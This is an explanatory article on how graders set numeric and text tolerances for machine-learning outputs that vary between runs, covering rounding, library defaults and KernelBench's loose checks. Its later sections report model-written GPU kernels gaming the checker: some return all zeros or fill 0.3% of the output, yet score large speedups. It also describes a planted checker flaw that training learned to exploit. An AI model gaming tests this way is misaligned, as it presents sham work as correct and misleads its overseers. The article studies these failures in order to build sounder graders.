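# Tolerance Thresholds for Grading Machine-Learning Outputs That Vary Between Runs

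## Why can correct outputs differ, and why does a grader need a tolerance?

In automatic grading, one program decides whether another program's output is correct. Machine learning relies on it heavily. Developers of numerical software run tests after every change, benchmark organisers score thousands of submitted answers, and AI companies train language models on a reward that a program gives for correct answers. In each case, a checker compares the output with a reference (the number, array or text it treats as correct) and returns pass or fail.

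In machine learning, two runs of the same correct procedure can give slightly different results, and so can two different correct procedures. The simplest grading rule, which accepts only outputs identical to the reference, therefore often rejects correct ones. To avoid this, a grader needs a limit on how much difference to accept. For numbers, the limit is a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still passes. For text, it is usually a cut-off, the lowest similarity score that counts as a match.

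### The two errors a checker can make

A program that averages 100 numbers whose sum is 250 should return the reference value, 2.5. A correct program working in fp32, the common 32-bit number format, might return 2.5000002 because of rounding. A faulty program that divides by 99 instead of 100 returns about 2.525. A checker that requires exact equality fails both programs, and failing the correct one is a false rejection. With a tolerance of 0.001, the checker passes the correct program and fails the faulty one. With a tolerance of 0.05, it passes both, and passing the faulty one is a false acceptance.

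A tolerance is harder to set for text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which a language model wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman many times. Some versions gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City". Both are true. Suppose the first is the reference and a third version says "Albany, New York", which is false. "New York City" and "Albany, New York" each share two words with the reference, so no cut-off on the number of shared words can accept the true answer and reject the false one. Scores such as BERTScore, which compares words using vectors from a language model, are meant to do better. Even "New York City" is correct only for some purposes, since a question about the borough where Feynman was born would need "Queens".

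The same problem can arise when a checker compares numbers as text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checkers used in training, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but do not match as strings. It also cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, although every answer was mathematically identical to its reference.

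### Where the differences come from

Training a neural network starts from random weights and usually presents the data in a random order. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, fixes each of these choices. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models in three groups of five and measured the standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error) in each group. It was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the effects of starting weights and data order were independent, they would normally combine to about 0.0105, so the two overlap. Five runs per group give only a rough estimate, but the result suggests that fixing one seed removes little of the spread.

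*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment, which recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds in ninety new pairings. The outcome depended on the combination, and a seed's original score did not predict how well its weights did with other data orders or how well its data order did with other weights.

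These differences can be large enough to affect a grade. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run made scores vary about twice as much as the ±3.4 percentage points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

Sampling adds randomness after training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it take the most probable token each time, a method called greedy decoding. In principle, this should give the same text on every run, but it often doesn't because of rounding.

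Computers store most fractions with a fixed number of binary digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next value above 1 is 1.0078125 (1 + 1/128), and any sum less than halfway there rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first therefore gives a total of 1.0078125, while adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.

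| Order of addition | After the first step | Exact value of the second step | Stored result in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | about 0.0043 | about 1.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, rounded to 1.0 | about 1.0027 | 1.0 |

The true sum is 1.0043, which bf16 cannot store exactly. Both orders are valid, but a checker that required an exact match with one result would reject the other. In fp32, the two orders give the same result for these three numbers but can differ for others.

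More precise formats reduce this variation but don't eliminate it. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of a million fp64 (64-bit) numbers and saw their sums change by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³. The physics program CP2K has correctness tests with tolerances as low as 10⁻¹⁴, which is smaller than that change.

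A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. Some GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, add each piece as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition can change between runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times with identical inputs and one such operation as the only source of variation. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar losses.

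Language-model servers mostly avoid kernels of that type. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in their outputs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the kernels split their sums, so one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. The company requested 1,000 greedy completions of the Feynman prompt from a 235-billion-parameter model and received 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at token 103, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City".

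Outputs can also differ because of hardware and library versions. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list several such causes that they had to deal with to make a training run repeatable on different machines. Some processors compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed yields different random numbers on different platforms because each has its own generator.

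The last source of variation is that the same computation can be implemented correctly in more than one way. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has several implementations of attention, a central operation in language models. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that they add numbers in different orders and may not agree bit for bit. Results can also differ between inference engines, the programs that run a trained model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared four engines and found that one 7-billion-parameter model scored between 74.07% and 78.62% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while another model's scores stayed within 0.22 points.

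### How far language-model outputs move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the text of more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere between settings in bf16, against 2.2% in fp32. Even so, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy on that set was only about one percentage point in bf16. On AIME'24, a competition paper, the standard deviation was 9.15 points in bf16 and zero in fp32. Accuracy varied more there in bf16 because the paper has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

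Changing the number format has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bf16 with fp16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. The two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The texts usually diverged where two candidate tokens were almost tied. A tiny rounding difference reversed their order, and the model then generated every later token from different preceding text.

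Their programming results show that a grader requiring an exact match would flag many differences that don't affect test outcomes. For one 3-billion-parameter model, only 26.2% of the programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run against the benchmark's tests. On GSM8K, however, the same model's final answer switched between right and wrong for 19% of the problems. A tolerance should not be wide enough to hide changes of that kind.

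### What can be removed, and what cannot

Developers can prevent much of this variation by fixing seeds and telling PyTorch to use deterministic algorithms, which give the same result on every run. On language-model servers, they can use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical completions with such kernels.

The slowdown from deterministic inference has shrunk recently. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into two popular engines. Those built-in modes also don't always produce matching results. In tests for *Vosti* (2026), one deterministic configuration matched on every comparison of batch sizes but on only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text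 in one pass and generating it token by token.

Repeatability on one machine also doesn't guarantee agreement between machines. Du and colleagues found that deterministic settings made runs identical within each of two number formats but didn't bring the two formats' results any closer together. Donaghy and colleagues did get identical bits on processors from different makers by using the same order of addition and rounding convention everywhere, which slowed the computation somewhat.

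None of this helps much when the grader's author does not control the program under test. Suppose that a reference program adds from left to right and a submitted program adds in pairs. Each can be repeatable, and their results will still differ in the last digits on every run. *CertiSum* (2026) explains that the difference disappears if both programs sum without intermediate rounding and round once at the end, since the correctly rounded sum is unique. But a benchmark for faster GPU kernels can hardly require the reference's order of addition, because splitting a sum differently is a standard way to gain speed. Text outputs also vary in this way, since no seed makes two people, or two models, choose the same wording for the same fact.

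Even where all randomness can be removed, there is a reason to keep some. A fixed seed can hide faults that only a different random input would expose, as Xia, Dutta and colleagues point out in *FASER*, a study of tests in machine-learning projects.

### Loose limits and tight limits

Widening a tolerance can only turn failures into passes, so false rejections fall or stay the same, and false acceptances rise or stay the same. If every correct output is closer to the reference than every wrong one, as in the averaging example, some tolerance avoids both errors. If some wrong outputs are as close to the reference as some correct ones, or closer, no tolerance avoids both, and whoever sets it must decide how many errors of each type to accept.

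In software testing, too tight a limit can make a test flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviews 651 articles and lists random seeds, floating-point arithmetic, parallel hardware and too narrow an accepted range among the causes. It cites a report that around 16% of Google's tests were flaky. Even if each of 100 independent tests wrongly fails only 1% of the time, a run of all 100 has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

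Developers respond to this variation by loosening their tests' tolerances. Xia and colleagues examined 87 tests with random outcomes and found 23 whose limits they could tighten while keeping an estimated pass rate above 99%. One test of an algorithm that tries to fool a classifier required the classifier's accuracy to end up below 0.5. When the researchers planted a sign error that weakened the algorithm, the accuracy rose but stayed under 0.5, so the test still passed. They estimated that a limit of 0.29 would be better. This example supports Thinking Machines Lab's objection to raising the tolerance on a failing test before anyone knows why it fails.

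The right balance between false rejections and false acceptances depends on how the verdict will be used. A developer can rerun a suspicious test, so an occasional false rejection wastes time and reduces trust somewhat, while a false acceptance may let a fault reach users. On a leaderboard, the ranking matters more than any single verdict. Errors that affect all entries equally may leave the ranking mostly unchanged, but a checker that rejects one way of writing fractions penalises the models that write them that way. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

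False acceptances are most dangerous in training. Gupta and Joshi show that if the checker's errors are random, with a false-acceptance rate a and a false-rejection rate r, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − a − r. By that formula the two kinds of error do equal harm, so a wider tolerance helps whenever it lowers r by more than it raises a. Experiments mostly support the claim that random errors have a mild effect. One model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

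The formula stops applying once a model can learn what triggers the error. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker had a planted flaw that rewarded wrong responses containing the word "python". Training reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A tolerance that is too wide is more like this flaw than like random noise, because the same wrong output passes every time and training can reinforce it.

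## What does a numeric tolerance check compute?

Most checkers for arrays of numbers use the same formula. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical arrays, and PyTorch's *torch.testing*, a set of functions for writing tests, both accept an output a as a match for a reference b if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

A numeric tolerance check measures the difference, in either direction, between each element of the output and the matching element of the reference. An element passes if this difference is within the sum of two allowances. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance in the units of the data. The relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the reference element's size, so an rtol of 0.01 allows 1%. An array passes only if every element does.

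Suppose atol and rtol are both 0.01. For a reference value of 1000, the allowed error is 0.01 + 10 = 10.01, or about 1%. For a reference value of 1, it is 0.02, or 2%. For 0.0000025, it is still about 0.01, or 4,000 times the value itself. An output of zero passes, and so does −0.005, which has the wrong sign and is 2,000 times too large in magnitude. If all the correct values in an array are this small, an all-zero output also passes, as has happened with GPU kernels.

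The two allowances are equal when |b| = atol/rtol, which is 1 in this example. The check is effectively relative for much larger reference values and effectively absolute for much smaller ones. An author who thinks of a test as "accurate to 1%" may not notice that most reference values are below 1 in magnitude, where the absolute allowance is larger.

The formula is also asymmetric, because only the reference sets the relative allowance. With atol = 0 and rtol = 0.1, an output of 100 passes against a reference of 111, since the difference is 11 and the allowance is 11.1. Swapping the two numbers lowers the allowance to 10, and the check fails. The order rarely matters at small tolerances. Barker (2015) calculates in *PEP 485*, the proposal for Python's `math.isclose`, that the two allowances differ by about rtol² times the value. At an rtol of 10⁻⁹, this difference is smaller than the rounding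 error of fp64.

Barker chose a symmetric rule for Python:

|a − b| ≤ max(rtol·max(|a|, |b|), atol)

The Python rule scales the relative allowance by the larger number, so at a 10% tolerance, 100 and 111 match in either order. Barker accepts that an asymmetric test is better for checking whether a computed value is within some percentage of a known one, which is what graders usually check. The Python rule also takes the larger of the relative and absolute allowances instead of adding them. With both tolerances at 0.01 and a reference of 1, it allows a difference of 0.01, as a reader would probably expect, while the NumPy formula allows 0.02.

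### Why zero needs its own allowance

A purely relative check fails when the correct answer is zero, because the allowed error is then also zero. The sine of π is zero, but fp64 cannot represent π exactly, so the computed sine is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. With atol = 0, a checker rejects this result at any rtol. NumPy's documentation has a similar example, which uses an atol of 10⁻¹⁵ to accept the result.

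The right atol depends on the calculation. Dawson (2012), in *In-depth*, a programmer's guide to comparing floating-point numbers, suggests that when a zero comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, atol should be proportional to those numbers. A difference of 0.0078 is large for numbers around 1, but it is the smallest non-zero difference that fp32 can produce between two numbers near 67,329.

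Barker therefore set Python's default atol to zero. A test that compares a result with zero then fails the first time, and its author has to choose a value. A non-zero default can silently pass wrong answers. NumPy's isclose function has a non-zero default, and with its standard settings it treats 1 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ as close, although one is twice the other. Barker also considered a tolerance that would apply only when one of the numbers is exactly zero. That would have made 10⁻¹⁰ close to zero but not to 10⁻¹¹, even though 10⁻¹¹ is nearer to 10⁻¹⁰ than zero is.

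### Other ways to measure the difference

The gap between adjacent floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In fp32, the gap is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ between 1 and 2, and it reaches 2 just above 16,777,216. The gap at a given value is called a unit in the last place, or ULP, and some checkers measure the difference between two values in ULPs. Dawson describes a quick way to do this. The bit patterns of neighbouring numbers with the same sign are consecutive when read as integers, so subtracting the integers gives the number of steps between the two values.

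A limit in ULPs adapts to both the size of the number and its format. Debian's test code file *gtest_assert_float_eq.h* allows four. According to its comments, a single operation is off by at most half a ULP, and four should be enough for ordinary use.

Distance in ULPs is also misleading near zero, where representable numbers are very close together. Adding fp32's version of 0.1 ten times gives 1.00000012, one ULP away from 1. If the program then subtracts 1, it should get zero but gets 0.00000012. The absolute error is the same, but Dawson calculates that this result is 872,415,232 ULPs from zero. At the other end of the range, the largest finite number is one ULP from infinity, so a four-ULP check can accept a finite answer when the correct one is infinite.

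A second alternative is to scale the error by the largest element in the reference array. AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines*, written for software that runs models on Amazon's AI chips, use this rule:

(|a − b| − atol) / max|b| ≤ rtol

This is meant to avoid rejecting correct elements near zero. Such an element is often the sum of large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, a study of tests for GPU kernels, explains that the rounding error of a sum grows with the size of its terms, while cancellation can make the result arbitrarily small. A correct kernel's relative error therefore has no upper limit. If all the elements are sums of terms of similar size, the largest element is a reasonable guide to the possible rounding error.

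Scaling the tolerance to the largest element works poorly when small elements matter. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.9 to one token and 0.0001 to another. At an rtol of 0.01, every element may be off by 0.009, so the second probability can be about 90 times too large and still pass. One very large element also loosens the check for the whole array. Shi describes a proposal from the chipmaker AMD that keeps a relative allowance for each element and scales only atol by the largest element, rounded down to a power of two. The proposal would replace a fixed atol of 100 in some of the company's tests.

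A third approach compares whole arrays. The L2 norm of an array is the square root of the sum of its squared elements, and the relative norm error is the norm of the difference divided by the norm of the reference. This measure can detect a small error that affects every element. If all outputs are 1% too large, each one passes PyTorch's default tolerance for bf16, but the relative norm error is 1%, which exceeds a limit of 0.5%.

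A check that compares the norm of the difference with the norm of the expected array can miss a few bad elements, because they have little effect on the total. An array of a million ones has a norm of 1,000. A 1% limit allows the difference to have a norm of 10, so the array passes even if 100 of its elements come out as zero. The same thing can happen across inputs. One of AWS Neuron's measures divides the root mean square of the chip's errors over all test inputs by that of an ordinary processor working in the same format. If 19 inputs have half the processor's error and one has 3.5 times as much, the overall ratio is about 0.92, so the chip appears more accurate than the processor. The guidelines therefore also require the ratio of error norms to stay below 3 for each input, and the ratio of the largest single errors to stay below 5.

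The table shows how much error each check allows in an fp32 array of three elements: 1000, 1 and 0.0000025.

| Check | At 1000 | At 1 | At 0.0000025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| rtol = 0.01, atol = 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 ULPs (upwards) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1% of the largest element | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% of the norm | 10, if the others are exact | 10, if the others are exact | 10, if the others are exact |

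### Library defaults

Rounding a number to the nearest value in bf16 can change it by up to 0.39%, compared with 0.000006% in fp32. A relative tolerance tight enough for fp32 would therefore reject most correct bf16 results, and one loose enough for bf16 would miss large faults in fp32. For this reason, PyTorch's default tolerances depend on the format, while NumPy's are the same for every format.

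| Function and format | rtol | atol | Largest relative error from one rounding | Reference size at which the two allowances are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch assert_close, bf16 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.0006 |
| PyTorch assert_close, fp16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
| PyTorch assert_close, fp32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.7 |
| PyTorch assert_close, fp64 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
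| NumPy isclose, all formats | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | varies | 0.001 |
| NumPy assert_allclose, all formats | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | varies | none |

PyTorch's relative tolerances are about 2 times the rounding limit in fp16, 4 times in bf16, 22 times in fp32 and 900 million times in fp64, so they follow no single formula. A comment in PyTorch's source code refers readers to an analysis of logged test runs. Bounds from rounding theory can give a firmer basis for choosing tolerances.

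In fp32, atol provides most of PyTorch's default allowance for any reference value with magnitude below 7.7 (see the last column of the table), a range that includes most of the numbers inside a typical neural network. For a reference of 0.001, the defaults allow an error of up to 1%, thousands of times the nominal rtol.

NumPy's two functions can disagree about the same pair of numbers. The test function, assert_allclose, has no absolute tolerance by default, so it rejects an output of 0 against a reference of 10⁻¹⁴, while isclose accepts it. The default rtol in assert_allclose also allows for fewer than two worst-case roundings in fp32. An undefined result, such as 0/0, is stored as "not a number" (NaN). By default, assert_allclose treats NaNs in the same positions as equal, but isclose and PyTorch's function do not. NumPy's test function also stretches a single reference number to fit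 the shape of the output, so an empty output passes against any single number unless the test's author turns on strict mode.

Test authors often replace the defaults. On a mailing list for NumPy's developers, Josef described how he handles a failing test. He calculates the largest absolute and relative differences to see how much atol and rtol would have to change for the test to pass, then decides whether the difference is acceptable or a bug. That decision is easy to skip. Shi found that 178 of 397 relative tolerances for bf16 in the tests of 11 kernel libraries were at least as large as PyTorch's default. One bf16 test in Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, had an atol of 10,000.

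The defaults can also be too strict, because the formula measures the distance from the reference rather than from the true answer. In Shi's example, a bf16 kernel returned 0.00146484, and a far more precise fp64 calculation gave 0.00146491. The reference, a bf16 calculation in PyTorch, was 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. The kernel's result was almost exactly right, but it differed from the reference by nine times the default allowance. In Shi's experiments, PyTorch's defaults rejected 24% of runs of correct Liger kernels, often for this reason.

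### Answers that are a single number

Many benchmarks ask a model for one number, such as the height of a bar in a chart. The usual allowance in chart question answering is 5% of the reference. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ten earlier benchmarks and models that use it, and it remains in use. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) gives the rule as

|a − b| / max(|b|, 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05

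This is the standard formula with rtol = 0.05 and almost no absolute tolerance. The 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero, but when the reference is zero, the answer must still be within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of zero.

The rule works badly for years. *EvoChart* (2024), another chart benchmark, points out that it accepts 1995 when the answer is 2008. It accepts every other year from 1908 to 2108 too. Years are counted from an arbitrary starting point, so dividing an error by the year doesn't measure how far off the answer is. Celsius temperatures have the same problem. 5% of 20 °C is one degree, but 5% of the same temperature in kelvin (293 K) is almost 15 degrees. Percentages can also be awkward. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, the rule accepts 94% as its accuracy but rejects 6% as its error rate, though the two answers are equivalent.

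*ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) requires an exact match for years and keeps the 5% margin for other numbers. *SketchVL* (2026) gives the same instruction to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is right. An exact match is reasonable when the chart prints the year. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) allows an error of one year for historical dates that are estimates. Both rules measure the error in years rather than as a percentage of the date.

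A percentage allowance is also unnecessary when the chart prints the value. *EvoChart* labels each question by whether the answer is printed in the chart or must be estimated, and allows a 5% error only for estimates. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that extract the contents of documents, similarly allows small differences when a value must be read from an axis. But writing a printed 1,250 as 1,350 should receive a substantial penalty, and writing it as 1250 should receive none.

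Even for estimates read from a bar chart, a tolerance based on the range of the axis would fit better than 5% of the value, because how precisely someone can read a bar depends mostly on that range. On an axis from 0 to 1,000, the 5% rule allows an error of 50 for a bar of height 1,000 and only 0.5 for a bar of height 10, although the two are about equally hard to read.

A grader's author can also compare the tolerance with the nearest plausible wrong answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) did this for questions about the returns of investment funds, where each fund has two plans with different returns. Its tolerance was 5% of the reference, with a minimum of 0.5 points. For one fund, the other plan's figure was 0.75 points from the reference and the tolerance was 0.74, so a slightly wider limit would have accepted the wrong plan. The study therefore used an answer's wording, not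 its number, to decide which plan it referred to. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of figures in Norwegian law, treats two numbers as equal only if they differ by less than 0.000001. An answer that matches an earlier version of the law counts as outdated, however close it is to the current figure.

Hand calculations need a tolerance because people and models round their inputs and intermediate results. *MedPhysBench* (2026) estimated how large it should be for medical physics. For each type of problem and difficulty level, it randomly changed the decimal inputs of 300 problems by up to 0.05%, 20 times per problem, and recorded the largest change in each answer. It then took the 99th percentile across problems, added an allowance for rounding the final answer, and chose the smallest tolerance that covered the total from 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The tolerance was 1% for most types of problem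 and 2% for radioactive decay.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, writes the acceptable range into each reference answer. For a judge's term of 1 year and 161 days, it accepts 1 year plus 160 to 162 days. Setting a range for each answer takes more work than setting one percentage for the whole benchmark, but it can handle dates, durations and rough estimates in the same set.

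### Matching the measure to the quantity

Robinson (2022) argues in *Operator Tolerance Conformance Considerations*, a presentation on testing the basic operations of neural networks, that no single measure works for all of them. Some operations, such as slicing or transposing an array, only move data, and taking a maximum or an absolute value involves no rounding. But long sums accumulate error. If each of 100 additions of positive numbers is off by one ULP, the total can be off by up to about 100 ULPs. The table extends this approach to the other quantities above.

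| Quantity | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Copied or rearranged data, counts, printed figures, legal values | Exact equality, after removing differences in formatting |
| Result of a few arithmetic operations, well away from zero | A few ULPs, or an rtol a few times the format's rounding limit |
| Result that should be zero after a subtraction | An atol proportional to the numbers subtracted |
| Array whose elements are long sums of similar-sized terms | An rtol for each element plus an atol scaled by the largest element |
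| Whole output of a network layer | Relative norm error, plus a limit on the worst element |
| Date, or temperature in Celsius | An atol in years or degrees |
| Value estimated from a chart | An allowance based on the range of the axis |
| Hand calculation with rounded inputs | A percentage based on how much rounding changes the answer |

One operation can need more than one row of this table. Robinson notes that relative and ULP limits work well for the logarithm of 1,000 but cause trouble for inputs around 1, where the logarithm is close to zero. A test author can add an absolute allowance for inputs in that range or leave them out, but a test that leaves them out will not detect faults there.

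## What gets through when a numeric tolerance is too loose?

At worst, a checker with a loose tolerance accepts programs that do almost none of the required work. The best-studied example is KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels written by language models.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 PyTorch programs for language models to speed up. Of these, 100 are single operations, 100 are short chains of operations and 50 are whole neural networks. A kernel counts as a success only if it is correct and beats PyTorch's speed by a chosen factor. To test correctness, KernelBench runs the kernel and the PyTorch reference on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs using the allclose rule, with atol and rtol set to the same value.

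KernelBench first set both its absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01 for every problem. By March 2026, the date of the code that Shi cites, both were 0.0001 for fp32 and still 0.01 for fp16 and bf16. For a reference value of 1, the total allowance in fp32 therefore fell from 0.02 to 0.0002. Studies of KernelBench have used different tolerances, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Arrays of zeros

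Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average correct value is about 0.0000025. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a kernel returning only zeros therefore passes every test at a tolerance of 0.01.

More tests of the same type would not catch an all-zero output. KernelBench draws these inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, which keeps the largest correct value in a row at about 1.6 times the average. Zeros therefore pass a tolerance of 0.01 whenever a row has more than about 160 numbers, and the newer fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 when it has more than about 16,000.

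The evaluation organisation METR dealt with this problem in February 2025, when the tolerance was still 0.01 everywhere. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, it removed 45 of the 250 problems because their outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, hardly changed with the random seed, or were too uniform.

KernelBench's developers responded later that year with a revised version, described in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. They fixed many of the problems, such as those where a multiplication shrank the outputs to almost nothing, but kept large reductions that also occur in real networks. They also enlarged many arrays, because some kernels finished too quickly to time accurately. Larger arrays can worsen the softmax flaw, because softmax values are smaller in longer rows.

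The flaw was still present in September 2026. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, examined 60 of the single-operation problems in bf16, with a tolerance of 0.01. An array of zeros passed on four of them, and on two of those it would also pass the fp32 tolerance.

| Problem | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at 0.01 (bf16) | Zeros pass at 0.0001 (fp32) |
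|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Two wrong softmax kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' results passed this way. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual values were only about 0.001, so the errors stayed within the tolerance. KernelBench scored it as 1.741 times as fast as PyTorch, and the team considered it their best result for two days. It would have failed under the fp32 tolerance.

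The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. The researchers looked into it only because no GPU could move the data that fast. KernelBench also checks for cheating by looking for calls to existing libraries, but neither kernel made any.

Agarwal and colleagues propose three further checks, any one of which would have caught both kernels. The first measures error relative to the size of the whole output, so an array of zeros has an error of 100%. The second checks whether the kernel filled in as much of the output as the reference did. The third tests a known property of the operation, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. The flaw is easy to introduce by accident. In the first draft of Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark, the largest correct value for one problem was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance.

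In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three problems whose correct output is zero for every input. One reduces each row to its maximum and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which leaves zero. Kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned zeros without doing the calculation and scored speedups of 34 to 235 times. No tolerance can distinguish these kernels from ones that compute the answer, so the researchers removed the problems.

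### How many faults the check misses

Du and colleagues measured how often a wrong kernel passes at the original tolerance of 0.01. They used mutation analysis, a software-testing method that plants small faults in correct programs and counts how many the tests detect.

The researchers began with correct kernels for 188 of the single-operation and short-chain problems. A language model wrote these kernels, and the researchers kept only those that matched the benchmark's references. They then applied 124 rules that each make one small change, such as turning a plus sign into a minus or skipping the last step of a loop. This produced 10,303 altered kernels. After they discarded 1,594 that did not compile and 456 that were duplicates or had no real change, 8,253 remained.

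Some of the remaining changes might be harmless, so the researchers counted a change as a fault only if they found an input on which the altered kernel failed and the correct one passed. They confirmed 7,384 faults this way. The other 869 changes may include real faults whose errors stayed within the tolerance on every input tried, and the measured miss rate excludes those faults.

KernelBench's own five inputs missed 1,248 of the confirmed faults, or 16.9%. The miss rate was below about 10% in half of the problems, but between 40% and 73% in some problems with long sums or transposed convolutions (an operation that enlarges images). It also depended on the type of fault.

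| Type of fault | Example | Confirmed faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus changed to minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Last of several equal maxima chosen instead of the first | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last item of a sum skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | A wait between parallel threads removed | 400 | 27.8% |
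| Precision | Result stored in fp16 instead of fp32 | 271 | 78.6% |

Arithmetic faults usually change many values by a lot, so even a loose tolerance catches most of them. Boundary faults are harder to detect. Skipping one of several hundred positive terms changes a sum by less than 1%. Other boundary faults appear only when an array does not divide evenly into the blocks that a GPU processes, so KernelBench's arrays, which divide evenly, do not expose them.

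The miss rate for precision faults should be read with some caution, because one rule, which stores a result in fp16, produced 183 of the 271 faults and 169 of the misses. The miss rate for the other precision faults was 50%. Rounding to fp16 normally changes a number by at most 0.05%, which many users would accept. Precision faults also make up only about 17% of all misses, compared with 32% for boundary faults.

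The researchers found a miss rate of 17.3% for whole networks. They searched less thoroughly for inputs that would confirm a fault, so the true rate may be higher. If unconfirmed faults are included, 43.0% of faults passed in whole networks, compared with 25.7% in the smaller problems. The share was 90% in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, and 11% in ResNet-18, which repeatedly rescales its intermediate results.

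*MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for generating kernels, partly explains why faults get through. Later operations can absorb part of an earlier error, so a check on the final output may not detect it. In the paper's tests on chains of bf16 operations, every fixed tolerance either rejected correct outputs or missed faults.

### Inputs that reject correct kernels

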